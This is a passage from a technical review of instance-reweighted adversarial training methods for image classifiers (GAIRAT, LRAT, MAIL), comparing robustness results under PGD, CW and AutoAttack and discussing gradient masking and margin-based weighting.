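| PGD-20 | 53.76 | 43.89 | 46.73 |
| PGD+ | 50.32 | 43.27 | 46.08 |

Scaling did not help the attacker against networks trained with standard adversarial training or FAT, which were least robust at a scaling factor of 1. GAIRAT therefore went from leading standard adversarial training by 7.0 points under PGD-20 to trailing it by 2.8 under the scaled attack. The scaled attack succeeded on at least 18% of the test images on which PGD-20 had failed.

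Scaling the logits also nearly eliminates the difference between the two attacks. On unscaled logits, PGD+, with its 200 iterations, fools GAIRAT on 3.4 percentage points more images than PGD-20 does. On scaled logits, the difference is only 0.6 points, about the same as for standard training. Hitaj and colleagues also found that extra PGD steps barely changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so the GAIRAT team's own check, which used up to 100 steps, could not reveal the problem.

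### Why the scale matters

Croce and Hein made PGD more effective by dividing a model's logits, and here multiplying them did the same. The cross-entropy gradient shows how both can be true. If s is the factor applied to the logits, the gradient with respect to the pixels can be written as

∇L = s(1 − p(y)) · [ −∇z(y) + Σ q(i) ∇z(i) ]

q(i) = exp(s·z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(s·z(j))

where both sums run over the wrong classes only. The term in front of the bracket is positive, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the size of this term doesn't matter unless the computer rounds it to zero. The scale affects the attack's direction through q, which determines how much the attack tries to raise each wrong class.

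Suppose a network gives the true class a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8 and each of the other eight classes 0.5. With s = 1, the runner-up gets only 14% of the weight in q, so the attack mostly works to raise the other eight classes, which are much less likely to win. With s = 10, the runner-up gets 72%. As s grows further, the bracket approaches −∇z(y) + ∇z(runner-up), which is the gradient of the CW loss. PGD on strongly scaled logits is thus close to PGD on the CW loss, and the two attacks probably exposed the same weakness in GAIRAT.

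Scaling up the logits helps less when the network is more confident. With logits of 8 for the true class, 6 for the runner-up and 2 for the rest, the runner-up already has 87% of the weight at s = 1, so scaling can add little. It can also hurt, because at s = 10, p(y) is within about two billionths of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which makes the term that lowers the true class's logit vanish. In that case it would help to divide the logits rather than multiply them, which may be why scaling up didn't help against the other two training methods.

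Hitaj and colleagues call the problem gradient masking. The term fits if it includes gradients that point in a poor direction, but not in its usual sense of gradients that shrink to zero, because multiplying the logits would shrink them further. They attribute the weakness to the weights, which rescale the loss and so bias the network towards certain images. This may happen because training does little to separate the logits of images with almost no weight, which leaves q spread over many classes.

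Masking could also distort the count during training. GAIRAT computes κ with ordinary PGD on unscaled logits. If the weights make that attack less effective, vulnerable images will reach the maximum count, receive less weight and perhaps become more vulnerable still. Multiplying the logits while counting, with the rest of the method unchanged, would be an easy way to test this.

### Attacks that don't rely on cross-entropy

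The logit-scaling attack's factor of 10 was chosen with GAIRAT in mind, but AutoAttack needs no such choice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports how a GAIRAT-trained WRN-34-10 fared against each of AutoAttack's four attacks on CIFAR-10, and compares it with the paper's own method, ARoW. ARoW is a variant of TRADES that multiplies the penalty on each image by 1 − p(y), computed on the attacked version.

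| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 67.27 | 58.38 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 63.14 | 56.07 |
| APGD on the rescaled logit margin | 46.48 | 55.17 |
| FAB | 49.35 | 56.69 |
| Square Attack | 55.19 | 63.50 |

For ARoW, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is the weakest of the five attacks, as it should be. For GAIRAT, it lowers accuracy eight points further than APGD on cross-entropy does, which is the warning sign of gradient masking that Carlini and colleagues describe. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the rescaled margin lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by almost 17 points and ARoW's by less than one.

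The full AutoAttack ensemble fools the network on at least as many images as its best single attack does, so GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is at most 46.48% here. Standard adversarial training on the same architecture kept 53.98%. Masking accounts for GAIRAT's inflated PGD figures but not for its lower robustness, since a network could have misleading gradients and still be as robust as one trained in the standard way.

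The PGD figure may be inflated, because the paper selected each method's final model by its accuracy under PGD-10 on the test images. For a method prone to masking, that rule favours the checkpoint with the most masking. This may help explain why GAIRAT scores 67% here under PGD-20, against 58% in its original experiment on a similar network.

The deficit appears on other data too. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT's weights scored 70.29% under PGD-20, compared with 59.05% for standard training, but 38.26% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.66%. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods were almost equal under PGD-20, but GAIRAT was 2.2 points behind under AutoAttack.

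### The GAIRAT team's replies

The team argue that no defence built on one attack can resist every attack. They suggest that a developer should ideally train on examples from all known attacks, and leave doing this efficiently to future work.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* also reports, in an appendix, that CW lowers the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training to around 40% on a ResNet-18. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training on PGD and testing on CW, which it calls a common defect of defences that lack a proof of robustness. If that were right, GAIRAT would lose its advantage under CW but would be no worse than the method it modifies.

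Other researchers report much higher figures for standard training. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept 51.61% accuracy under CW. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack, a harder test, and lists 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 53.42% for a larger one from a 2020 paper on robust overfitting. The GAIRAT team may have measured their 40% at the end of training, after robust overfitting had set in, or used a stronger version of CW. Overfitting alone seems too small to explain the gap, since it lowered their WRN-32-10's accuracy under PGD-20 by about five points.

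A mismatch shared by both methods also can't explain why GAIRAT's accuracy drops so much more. In the experiments described next, switching the attack from PGD to CW lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for standard training and 10.5 points for GAIRAT.

### Local reweighting

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), two of whom had also worked on GAIRAT, explain this in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* by arguing that an image can be safe from one attack and vulnerable to another. Weights based on PGD then lead the network to ignore images that other attacks can exploit.

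They first report that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. Under the tanh rule, before normalisation, a weight that low means a count of at least 6 with λ = 0, or at least 5 with λ = −1. Their training settings probably raised the share of low weights. They used ten steps of only ε/10 from a random start, whereas the GAIRAT paper used steps of roughly ε/4. With their settings, even a linear classifier would give the maximum count to any image more than about 0.7ε from its boundary.

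Next they compared the most vulnerable fifth of the training images under each attack. They score the two attacks differently:

- For the version of an image that PGD produces, V = p(y), the probability on the true class.
- For the version that CW produces, V = p(y) − max p(i), the probability margin between the true class and the highest wrong one.

A lower V means a more vulnerable image. The 10,000 images with the lowest V under PGD differed from the 10,000 with the lowest V under CW, both on a network with standard adversarial training and on one trained with GAIRAT. The paper doesn't report how many images the two sets share, but in its two-dimensional plot, images in only one set outnumber those in both. If that is true of the full sets, they share fewer than 6,667 images. Two sets of 10,000 chosen at random would share about 2,000.

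This is good evidence that the two scores disagree, but it doesn't show that the attack is the reason. Suppose one attacked image has probability 0.30 on the true class and 0.65 on a single wrong class, and another has 0.25 on the true class and the rest spread evenly over nine wrong classes. The second is more vulnerable by p(y), but the first is more vulnerable by the margin (−0.35 against about +0.17), and only the first is misclassified. Changing the formula can therefore change the order even when the attacked images stay the same. Applying one formula to both attacks, or listing which images each attack fools, would have been a cleaner comparison.

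Even a clean disagreement between attacks would concern the effort each one needs, not an image's distance to the boundary, so it would undermine κ only to the extent that κ is meant to measure distance.

#### The method

Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) attacks each image in several ways and weights the resulting versions separately. With x̃ⱼ for the version made by attack j, it minimises the average over images of

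[C − Σⱼ ωⱼ]₊ · L(x, y) + Σⱼ ωⱼ · L(x̃ⱼ, y)

where [a]₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is a safety net. If an image resists every attack and its weights add up to less than C, the network still trains on the unaltered image. The weights come from

ωⱼ = α(1 − Vⱼ)^β

in which α and β are tuning constants (this α has nothing to do with step size). Gao and colleagues used PGD and CW as the two attacks, with α = 2, β = 0.5 and C = 0.1, and normalised the total weight so that it averaged 1 over a batch.

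They describe this as reweighting within each image's set of versions, with no reweighting across images, but the formula also gives vulnerable images more total weight. Before normalisation, an image with V = 0.8 under PGD and 0.6 under CW gets a total weight of 2.2, while one with V = 0.2 under PGD and −0.5 under CW gets 4.2. That ratio is about two, whereas GAIRAT's rule with λ = 0 gives an image with κ = 0 about 22,000 times the weight of one with κ = 10.

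The safety net rarely applies at these settings, because the two weights add up to less than 0.1 only if the network gives the true class a probability above 99.75% on the image that PGD produced. Images keep a meaningful weight mainly because the weights slope gently.

#### The results

The table gives medians over five tests at ε = 8/255, with PGD-20 as the PGD attack.

| Data and network | Method | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
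|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| | GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| | LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | Standard AT | 83.42 | 53.13 | 52.26 | 46.21 |
| | GAIRAT | 82.11 | 62.74 | 44.63 | 44.63 (doubtful) |
| | LRAT | 83.02 | 55.01 | 53.72 | 46.13 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 92.38 | 55.97 | 52.90 | 47.84 |
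| | GAIRAT | 90.31 | 62.96 | 47.17 | 38.74 |
| | LRAT | 92.30 | 59.76 | 55.47 | 47.65 |

The paper lists GAIRAT's accuracy on the WRN-32-10 as 44.63 ± 0.18 under both CW and AutoAttack, and one of these figures is almost certainly a mistake. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce the same accuracy and the same spread, and GAIRAT's two results on the ResNet-18 are 13 points apart. On the WRN-32-10, TRADES with GAIRAT's weights scored 45.31% under CW and 37.82% under AutoAttack. GAIRAT's true AutoAttack accuracy on that network is therefore probably lower than 44.63%.

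On the ResNet-18, GAIRAT is 16 points behind standard training under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* reports a gap of eight points, 41.35% against 49.30%, for the same type of network. The size of the gap evidently depends on the training recipe.

LRAT avoids the collapse, but it doesn't improve on standard training under AutoAttack, the most important test, where its results differ by +0.03, −0.08 and −0.19 points. It gains under PGD and CW, the two attacks it trains on. The experiments include no network trained on both PGD and CW images with equal weights, so the gain under CW may come from training on CW images rather than from the weights. The team concede that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor, which they attribute to the same disagreement between attacks. The spreads they report, between about 0.1 and 0.3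 points, appear to come from repeating the test attacks, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

A further experiment is stronger evidence against the mismatch explanation than anything in the table. Gao and colleagues trained a network with GAIRAT's weighting function on images produced by CW, then tested it with CW and saw the same drop. The training and test attacks matched, so a mismatch can't have caused the drop. The weights might still have been wrong, since GAIRAT's count is by definition a count of PGD steps, or they might have been too steep.

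### Four explanations and what they predict

The explanations for GAIRAT's weakness overlap, but they lead to different predictions for an experiment that replaces κ with a more accurate measure of vulnerability and keeps everything else, including the steep weights, the same.

| Explanation | Who proposes it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The count mistakes vulnerable images for safe ones | Wang and colleagues | Accuracy under CW and AutoAttack recovers, at least to the level of standard training |
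| Vulnerability differs by attack | Gao and colleagues | Little changes if the new measure still relies on PGD alone |
| Gradient masking inflates the PGD results | Hitaj and colleagues | The gap between PGD and AutoAttack remains, if the steep weights cause the masking |
| The network neglects most of its training images | Fakorede and colleagues | Accuracy stays below standard training, because most images still have almost no weight |

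Fakorede and colleagues suggest neglect as a likely explanation. They tested two reweighting methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, the second of which uses probability margins. Both beat standard adversarial training under PGD but did much worse under CW, AutoAttack and FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. If a margin is the better measure, as Wang and colleagues believe, poor measurement can't be the only problem. Fakorede and colleagues' own method also gives vulnerable images more weight, yet it beat GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 by 11.1 points under CW and 9.6 under AutoAttack. It differs from GAIRAT in both its measure and its weights, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused GAIRAT's weaker results.

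One row of LRAT's ablation study, in which Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, comes closest to testing the measure. For this row, they trained the ResNet-18 on PGD images only and weighted each by 2√(1 − p(y)). The network kept 49.20% accuracy under CW and 47.72% under AutoAttack, within a point of standard training. GAIRAT had 45.77% and 32.57%.

This counts against Gao and colleagues' explanation. The weights came from a single attack, so by that explanation they should have lowered accuracy under others, but accuracy under CW was only half a point lower than with standard training. The result doesn't show whether bad measurement or neglect was the cause, because the measure and the weights changed together. The new measure is continuous, and the new weights are gentle, giving an image with p(y) = 0.9 a third of the weight of one with p(y) = 0.1.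 A fair test would train four networks, pairing each measure with both steep and gentle weights, and compare them under AutoAttack. If κ with gentle weights did as well as the new measure, the step count would be mostly ruled out as the cause.

### The same count with different weights

Two variants of GAIRAT come close to providing half of that test, since both keep the step count but differ in what they weight. In GAIR-TRADES, the weight ω applies to TRADES's classification loss on the unaltered image but not to TRADES's penalty, so a guarded image loses nearly all of its influence on the labels the network learns. Gao and colleagues found that this weighting lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.15% to 35.29% at epoch 60.

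GAIR-RST, which the GAIRAT team built for a comparison with extra training data, leaves the classification loss alone and uses the count to divide the penalty between two attacks:

L(x, y) + β [ ω · D(PGD version, x) + (1 − ω) · D(CW version, x) ]

Here D is the divergence between the model's probabilities on the attacked and unaltered images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model trains mostly on an image's PGD version if PGD easily fools it on that image, and mostly on the CW version if PGD fails, which is sensible because PGD may have missed a weakness. The two weights always add up to 1, so no image drops out of training.

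A WRN-28-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels kept 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust self-training, the method this one modifies, reached 59.53% with the same network and extra images. So using the step count did no visible harm when every image kept its full weight. The training also added CW examples, which may partly explain why accuracy didn't drop.

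RobustBench's entry for GAIRAT also uses the GAIR-RST model. In April 2026 it ranked 35th for CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel limit, with no warning that its AutoAttack result might be unreliable. The best entry, which used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, had 73.71%. Because the leaderboard lists the GAIR-RST model under the original paper's title, readers could easily mistake its 59.64% for the robustness of plain GAIRAT. The code repository for *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives only PGD-20 and PGD+ results for plain GAIRAT.

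The entry also doesn't show that the step count helps. The team tested GAIR-RST at ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255, while the robust self-training result is for 8/255. If robust self-training's accuracy falls roughly evenly as ε grows, from 89.69% with no attack to 59.53% at 8/255, the smaller bound would add about 0.36 points, which is more than GAIR-RST's lead of 0.11 points.

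## Probability margins: the proposed continuous replacement

To replace the step count, Wang and colleagues use a margin between the classifier's output probabilities. For an image x with true class y, it is

PM(x) = p(y) − max p(k), taking the maximum over the wrong classes k

The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the true class ties with another for the highest probability. A cat picture with probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for ship has a margin of about 0.45.

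They define three versions:

- PM-nat is the margin on the unaltered image.
- PM-adv is the margin on the final image of the training attack, after all K steps of PGD.
- PM-dif is the drop in the true class's probability between the unaltered image and the image that PGD has reached at step κ. It ignores the wrong classes, so the formula above doesn't cover it.

PM-adv takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs the classifier on the final image to compute the loss. PM-nat takes one more pass through the classifier, which TRADES already includes.

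### Path independence, margin by margin

Wang and colleagues call all three margins path-independent, arguing that PGD has no direct part in them. Only PM-nat fully fits that description, because the attack does not affect it.

PM-adv meets their literal definition of path independence, because two attacks that finish at the same image give the same value, whatever routes they took. But PM-adv does depend on where the attack finishes, and so on its start, loss and step size. Ordinary PGD failed after 50 steps on the image they used to discredit κ, while LM-PGD succeeded, so the final margin is positive for PGD but not for LM-PGD. With either measure, a developer who trained with PGD would wrongly conclude that this image stays correctly classified under attack.

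PM-dif fails even the literal definition, because it depends on a point partway along the route. In the one-pixel example, where the boundary lies 3 units to the left of the original image and a trap lies to the right, PGD from −1.5 finishes at −8 whether its step size is 2 or 1.25. The first misclassified point is −3.5 with steps of 2, which gives a PM-dif of 0.54, and −4 with steps of 1.25, which gives 0.64. PM-dif also can't be computed without κ, the count it was supposed to replace.

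PM-dif has a second, more important fault. Wang and colleagues intend a larger value of any of the three margins to mean a safer image. But if an attack lowers the true class's probability only from 0.99 to 0.97, PM-dif is 0.02, and a weighting rule that favours small values would give one of the safest images in the batch one of the largest weights. They left PM-dif out of their experiments, explaining that its range differs from the other two and its meaning is close to PM-nat's.

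The one-pixel example has two classes, so its probability margin is tanh(m/2), where m is the logit margin. The table gives all the measures for two starting points, with a step size of 2.

| Start of the attack | κ | PM-nat | PM-adv | PM-dif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 10 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.99 | 0.54 |

PM-nat is the same on every run, but its value makes the image appear safe even though the image is only 3 units from the boundary. PM-adv changes from 0.52 to −0.99 depending on where the attack starts. PM-dif also changes with the starting point, but in the wrong direction, with the "safer" value going to the run that fools the classifier.

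With a uniformly random start, PM-adv is −0.99 on 47% of draws and between 0.40 and 0.62 on the rest. κ split the draws the same way, because the trap that stops the count also determines the endpoint.

PM-adv does remove one source of noise. In the other one-pixel image, whose logit margin falls steadily to zero at −6, κ could be anything from 0 to 7 depending on the start. PGD always finishes at −8, so PM-adv is the same for every start (−0.76 if the logit margin falls by 1 per unit). PM-adv varies with the start only when different starts lead to endpoints with different margins. This variation is probably smaller in large networks than in the toy example, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's final losses cluster tightly across random starts. Nobody appears to have measured the spread of PM-adv itself.

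### From margin to weight

The training method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)):

ω = σ(−γ(PM − b))

The slope γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and the bias b is the margin at which the weight equals one half. MAIL then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the batch. As in GAIRAT, every weight is 1 during a burn-in period, which in MAIL lasts 74 epochs, until the first cut in the learning rate.

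MAIL has two main forms. MAIL-AT multiplies the loss on each attacked image x̃ by its weight, as GAIRAT does:

Σ ω · L(x̃, y)

MAIL-TRADES leaves the loss on the unaltered image alone and weights only the penalty for changed probabilities:

Σ [ L(x, y) + β · ω · D(x̃, x) ]

D is the divergence that TRADES penalises, and β, the penalty's strength, is 5. Both forms use PM-adv in the main experiments. The slope is 10 and the bias −0.5 in MAIL-AT, against 2 and 0 in MAIL-TRADES, and Wang and colleagues give the same values in their published code. The difference is enormous, as the weights before rescaling show:

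| PM-adv | MAIL-AT | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| −0.1 | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 |

Suppose that, after the attack, a batch of 100 images has 50 with a margin of 0.3, 40 with −0.2 and 10 with −0.8. MAIL-AT gives 83% of the total weight to the ten images with the lowest margin and 0.15% to the 50 still classified correctly. MAIL-TRADES gives 17% to those ten and 35% to those 50.

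The toy image gets a MAIL-AT weight of about 0.00004 when the attack starts at the original image and 0.99 when it starts at −1.5. Averaged over random starts, the weight is 0.47, the same as under GAIRAT with λ = −1, so the new measure is no improvement for this image.

MAIL-AT's bias also fits poorly with the argument for reweighting, that images close to the boundary matter most. An attacked image that finishes exactly on the boundary gets less than a hundredth of the weight of one that finishes deep inside a wrong class. GAIRAT gives all images with κ = 0 the same weight, whereas MAIL-AT gives an image with a margin of −1 about 55 times the weight of one with a margin of −0.1. The images deep inside a wrong class will include mislabelled ones, which a good classifier confidently assigns to their real class. Wang and colleagues warn that label noise may hurt MAIL more than it hurts standard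 training.

Other designs avoid this. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* makes an image's chance of selection inversely proportional to the absolute value of its logit margin, so confident errors are selected as rarely as confident successes. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can devise machine-learning methods, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a training method with margin-based weights that stay between 0.35 and 1.

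### The head-to-head with the step count

Wang and colleagues used κ, PM-nat and PM-adv to weight three training losses and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each. The third loss, MART, is an earlier method that already gives hard images more weight by multiplying a divergence penalty by 1 − p(y), computed on the unaltered image. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack, alongside the unweighted results from the paper's main comparison.

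| Training loss | No reweighting | κ | PM-nat | PM-adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.25 | 44.10 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 46.70 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 49.52 | 50.60 |

Both margins beat the step count with every loss. With standard adversarial training, the gain is nearly eight points, and the runs vary by about half a point. The gain barely shows under PGD-100, where accuracy was 54.14% with κ, 55.00% with PM-nat and 55.25% with PM-adv.

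In the standard AT row, more of the gain comes from the measure than one might expect, because the two weighting rules are similar. GAIRAT's tanh rule can be rewritten as a sigmoid. With K = 10 and λ = −1, it equals σ(8 − 2κ), while MAIL-AT's rule equals σ(−5 − 10·PM). The sigmoid's argument runs from 8 to −12 in GAIRAT and from 5 to −15 in MAIL-AT, so both rules are equally steep over the full range of their measures.

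GAIRAT and MAIL-AT can still weight the same images very differently. Suppose the classifier gets one attacked image wrong from step one onward, finishing with a margin of −0.05, while another image just survives the attack with a margin of 0.05. GAIRAT gives the first about 160,000 times the weight of the second, whereas MAIL-AT gives it 2.7 times as much. A continuous margin removes this sharp jump in weight, so replacing step counts with margins changes the spread of the weights as well as the order of the images. Both changes may contribute to the eight-point difference.

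The TRADES row is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that their step-count version is GAIR-TRADES, which weights the classification loss, whereas MAIL-TRADES weights the penalty. If they ran GAIR-TRADES as originally defined, the two methods differ in the measure, the steepness of the weights and the part of the loss they multiply. Where the weights go can matter a good deal, because *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that putting the step-count weight on MART's divergence penalty had little effect.

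PM-nat and PM-adv perform about equally in the first row, where the 0.15-point difference is well within the noise. PM-adv is ahead by half a point with MART and by a point with TRADES. Wang and colleagues say that it precisely describes the distance between the attacked image and the boundary. PM-adv's dependence on the endpoint seems to do no visible harm on average.

The GAIRAT figure of 36.32% under AutoAttack is less stable than its error bars suggest. The paper's main comparison reports 33.35%, apparently with the same network, data and settings. The gap is about five times the reported spread between runs.

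### Margins against no reweighting

Outperforming GAIRAT is a weak test of a new measure. If the faulty step count were GAIRAT's only problem, replacing it with a good measure would at least match standard training under CW and AutoAttack. The next table gives Wang and colleagues' averages over five runs, with 100 steps for PGD. The results for SVHN and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, are from the ResNet-18.

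| Data and network | Attack | Standard AT | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT | TRADES | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 48.91 | 54.81 | 55.25 | 52.66 | 53.68 |
| | CW | 51.61 | 39.86 | 48.88 | 52.30 | 52.89 |
| | AutoAttack | 44.90 | 33.35 | 44.22 | 48.10 | 50.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | PGD | 49.43 | 58.74 | 58.86 | 54.88 | 57.40 |
| | CW | 53.38 | 45.57 | 51.26 | 56.18 | 56.20 |
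| | AutoAttack | 48.46 | 40.30 | 47.10 | 53.40 | 53.90 |
| SVHN | PGD | 54.76 | 64.67 | 65.54 | 55.12 | 58.40 |
| | AutoAttack | 46.58 | 37.00 | 41.12 | 45.74 | 49.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 28.69 | 25.74 | 27.62 | 29.83 | 30.28 |
| | AutoAttack | 24.76 | 17.54 | 22.44 | 24.90 | 24.80 |

MAIL-AT never matches standard training under AutoAttack. It recovers 94% of GAIRAT's deficit relative to standard training on the ResNet-18, 83% on the larger network, 68% on CIFAR-100 and only 43% on SVHN. Under CW, it recovers about three quarters on both CIFAR-10 networks. Wang and colleagues' diagnosis of the step count therefore explains much but not all of GAIRAT's deficit in these experiments.

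Even the near-tie on the ResNet-18 depends on a weak baseline. The 44.90% for standard training is three to four points below what Fakorede et al. and Gao et al. measured for the same type of network. MAIL-AT would be clearly behind either of their baselines.

Signs of gradient masking also remain. On the ResNet-18, accuracy is 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for standard training, 21 points lower for GAIRAT and 11 points lower for MAIL-AT. On SVHN, the gap is 24 points for MAIL-AT, almost as large as the 28 points for GAIRAT. So better measurement reduces the inflation of the PGD results but doesn't remove it.

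MAIL-TRADES does better. It beats unweighted TRADES under AutoAttack by 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 3.4 on SVHN, both many times the spread between runs. On the WRN-32-10 the gain is half a point, about the size of the noise, and on CIFAR-100 there is none. The authors recommend it as the default version of MAIL, sensibly enough. (Their statement that MAIL came first or second under all four attacks on CIFAR-10 counts the two versions as one method. On both networks MAIL-AT leads under PGD and MAIL-TRADES under CW and AutoAttack. Under APGD, MAIL-AT leads on the ResNet-18 and MAIL-TRADES on the WRN-32-10.)

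Part of the gain may come from giving up accuracy on unaltered images rather than from choosing the right images. On unaltered images, MAIL-TRADES is less accurate than TRADES by 2.2 points on the ResNet-18, 2.4 on the WRN-32-10 and 4.0 on SVHN. TRADES can make a similar trade without reweighting if its penalty is strengthened. In Holtz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, raising the penalty strength from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 62.4% to 56.5% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.2% to 26.9%. A fair comparison would tune unweighted TRADES until it matched MAIL-TRADES on unaltered images, then compare the two under attack.

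### What other teams found

There is less independent evidence on MAIL than there appears to be. Fakorede and colleagues include MAIL-AT in their CIFAR-10 comparison, but their results can't count as a second measurement because the accuracies under PGD, CW and AutoAttack match those in the original paper to the second decimal, including the spreads, on both networks. They list one of those networks as a WRN-34-10, while the original paper lists it as a WRN-32-10.

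They also tested MAIL-AT on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, where it scored 24.32% under PGD-20 and 17.61% under AutoAttack. Standard training scored 23.96% and 18.06%, and GAIRAT 17.21% and 12.92%. On CIFAR-10 networks, they ran two attacks that have no access to gradients. Under Square Attack, MAIL-AT scored 58.34%, compared with 60.12% for standard training and 51.97% for GAIRAT. The order was the same under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's responses to random changes. As in the earlier results, MAIL-AT did much better than GAIRAT but slightly worse than standard training, which uses no weights, except under PGD-20 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it did slightly better.

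In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) retrained each method three times themselves and got much lower accuracy for MAIL under AutoAttack.

| Data and network | Standard AT | GAIRAT | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | 48.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 variant | 45.6 | 37.6 | 41.2 |
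| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 variant | 23.7 | 19.8 | 16.7 |

On CIFAR-10, MAIL now recovers less than a fifth of GAIRAT's deficit, and on CIFAR-100 it does worse than GAIRAT. The result is hard to interpret because Kanai and colleagues give the bias as 0.5, while the MAIL paper and code use −0.5. The 0.5 may be a misprint. If it isn't, they tested a much flatter rule, under which an attacked image on the boundary gets a weight of 0.993 instead of 0.0067 and nearly all misclassified images count equally.

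Their GAIRAT weighting was also flatter than usual. They used λ = 3, which gives an image with κ = 10 about a fiftieth of the largest weight, whereas λ = −1 gives it less than a hundred-thousandth. GAIRAT still finished ten points behind standard training, so near-total neglect of the guarded images can't be the only reason for its weakness.

They also measured logit margins on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. For the ResNet-18 variant, the margin averaged 3.66 after standard training, 0.26 after GAIRAT and 0.03 after MAIL. They conclude that the weights shrink the margins of easy images without enlarging those of hard ones. Both reweighted networks also had unusually small cross-entropy gradients with respect to the pixels, which is the team's explanation for why PGD fails on them. The SPSA results support this explanation. SPSA lowered MAIL's accuracy to 49.1%, compared with 55.0% for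 PGD, though it was the weaker attack after standard training.

Holtz and colleagues report MAIL's one clear success against standard training on CIFAR-10. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031. On a WRN-32-10, accuracy under attack was 52.0% for MAIL, 48.0% for standard training and 43.4% for GAIRAT. On a small six-layer network, standard training did best at 42.9%, followed by GAIRAT at 40.7% and MAIL at 40.6%. At the much smaller bound of ε = 0.0078, MAIL beat standard training by 2.6 points on the small network and 4.2 on the large one.

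With 1,000 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. On the larger network at ε = 0.031, MAIL's results on unaltered images, under PGD and under AutoAttack are all within 0.2 points of those for plain TRADES. Its drop from PGD to AutoAttack is 1.7 points, far smaller than the 11.8-point drop that Wang and colleagues found for MAIL-AT. Holtz and colleagues may have run the TRADES version of MAIL there, though their table doesn't label it that way.

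### Logits, training attacks and the shape of the weights

The appendix to the MAIL paper reports tests that vary one component at a time, mostly with MAIL-TRADES, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Three of these tests are relevant to what the new measure contributed.

In the first test, Wang and colleagues replace the probability margin with the logit margin, and accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 50.60% to 49.20%. They had expected this, since logits have no fixed scale and typical margins could be ten times as large in one class as in another. But the test is weak evidence for preferring probabilities. The formula they print for the logit margin uses the unaltered image, so the natural comparison is PM-nat, which scored 49.52%, a difference of 0.3 points. They also don't mention a separate slope for the logit margin, and a slope of 2 that is gentle on a scale from −1 to 1 becomes steep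 when margins run to 3 or 4.

Next they change the attack that produces the training images, which also changes the endpoint at which PM-adv is measured. "KL" refers to TRADES's own attack, which increases the divergence from the original probabilities.

| Training attack | MAIL-AT: PGD | MAIL-AT: AutoAttack | MAIL-TRADES: PGD | MAIL-TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 55.25 | 44.22 | 54.84 | 49.90 |
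| CW | 65.55 | 37.20 | 57.55 | 50.20 |
| KL | 51.34 | 32.10 | 53.68 | 50.60 |

The choice of training attack barely changes MAIL-TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack, but it changes MAIL-AT's by 12 points. With the KL attack, MAIL-AT does slightly worse than GAIRAT despite training on a "path-independent" margin. With CW, it reaches 65.55% under PGD and 37.20% under AutoAttack, a wider gap than GAIRAT's. Each change of attack alters the training images as well as the margins, and there are no unweighted networks trained on CW or KL images for comparison, so the margins' dependence on the attack's endpoint may not be the main cause. But MAIL-AT's results clearly still depend on the training attack when it uses PM-adv.

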